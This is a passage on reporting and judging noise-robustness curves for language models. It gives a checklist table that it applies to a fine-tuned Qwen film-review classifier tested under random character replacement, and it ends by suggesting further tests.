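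These results also cover a single perturbation strength, so they show only one point on a curve, and they are already dated. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of AI-written code, dates GPT-5.4 to March 2026 and lists GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 after it. A short search in October 2026 found no published noise tests of these newer models or of the current Claude and Gemini models. It is therefore unknown whether these models still lose ten points to ordinary typos, and a company that uses one should test it on its own messages.

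### A reporting table

A reader can judge a published curve only if the paper gives the details the curve leaves out. The table lists the most important ones and applies them to the curve with the largest gain in Tao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. That curve is for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. As the share of replaced characters rose from 0 to 30%, accuracy fell from 91% to 74% for the noise-tuned model and from 91% to 55% for its clean-tuned control.

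| Item | What to report | Tao and colleagues, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Task, type of noise, maximum strength, comparison and acceptable clean loss | Gain of up to 19 points with clean accuracy preserved; no acceptable loss set in advance |
| Perturbation and unit | Operator, unit, protected parts, share of invalid inputs, and noise used in training | Random replacement, as a share of characters; no check for invalid inputs; training rate and coverage not given |
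| Levels | All strengths, including zero | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30% |
| Score | Rule for a correct answer, floor, and share of answers in the wrong form | Accuracy, with guessing at 50%; answers in the wrong form not counted separately |
| Clean check | Number of held-out items and interval for the difference | 91% for both models; no number of items or interval |
| Control | Same training without noise | Yes |
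| Noise types | Types in training and at least one other type | Only the type used in training |
| Repeats | Training runs and noise draws | One result for each model and level |

The curve's main strength is its control, which rules out ordinary fine-tuning as the cause of the gain. The curve omits the number of reviews. This hardly matters at 30% noise, where a 19-point difference would be clear with only 100 reviews, but it matters a great deal at 15%, where the lead is two points. The result on clean film reviews is reassuring, but the same model lost four points on clean news articles, which the curve doesn't show. Detecting a loss of that size would take about 900 articles if the two models' results were separate samples.

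The evidence suggests that this noise-tuned model classifies film reviews much better than its control when 30% of the characters are random. Calling it robust to noise would go too far, because its training included every type of noise in the test. Without further training, the researchers could test the two existing models on word deletion and recorded misspellings. If the lead held up, they could then retrain both with new random seeds.
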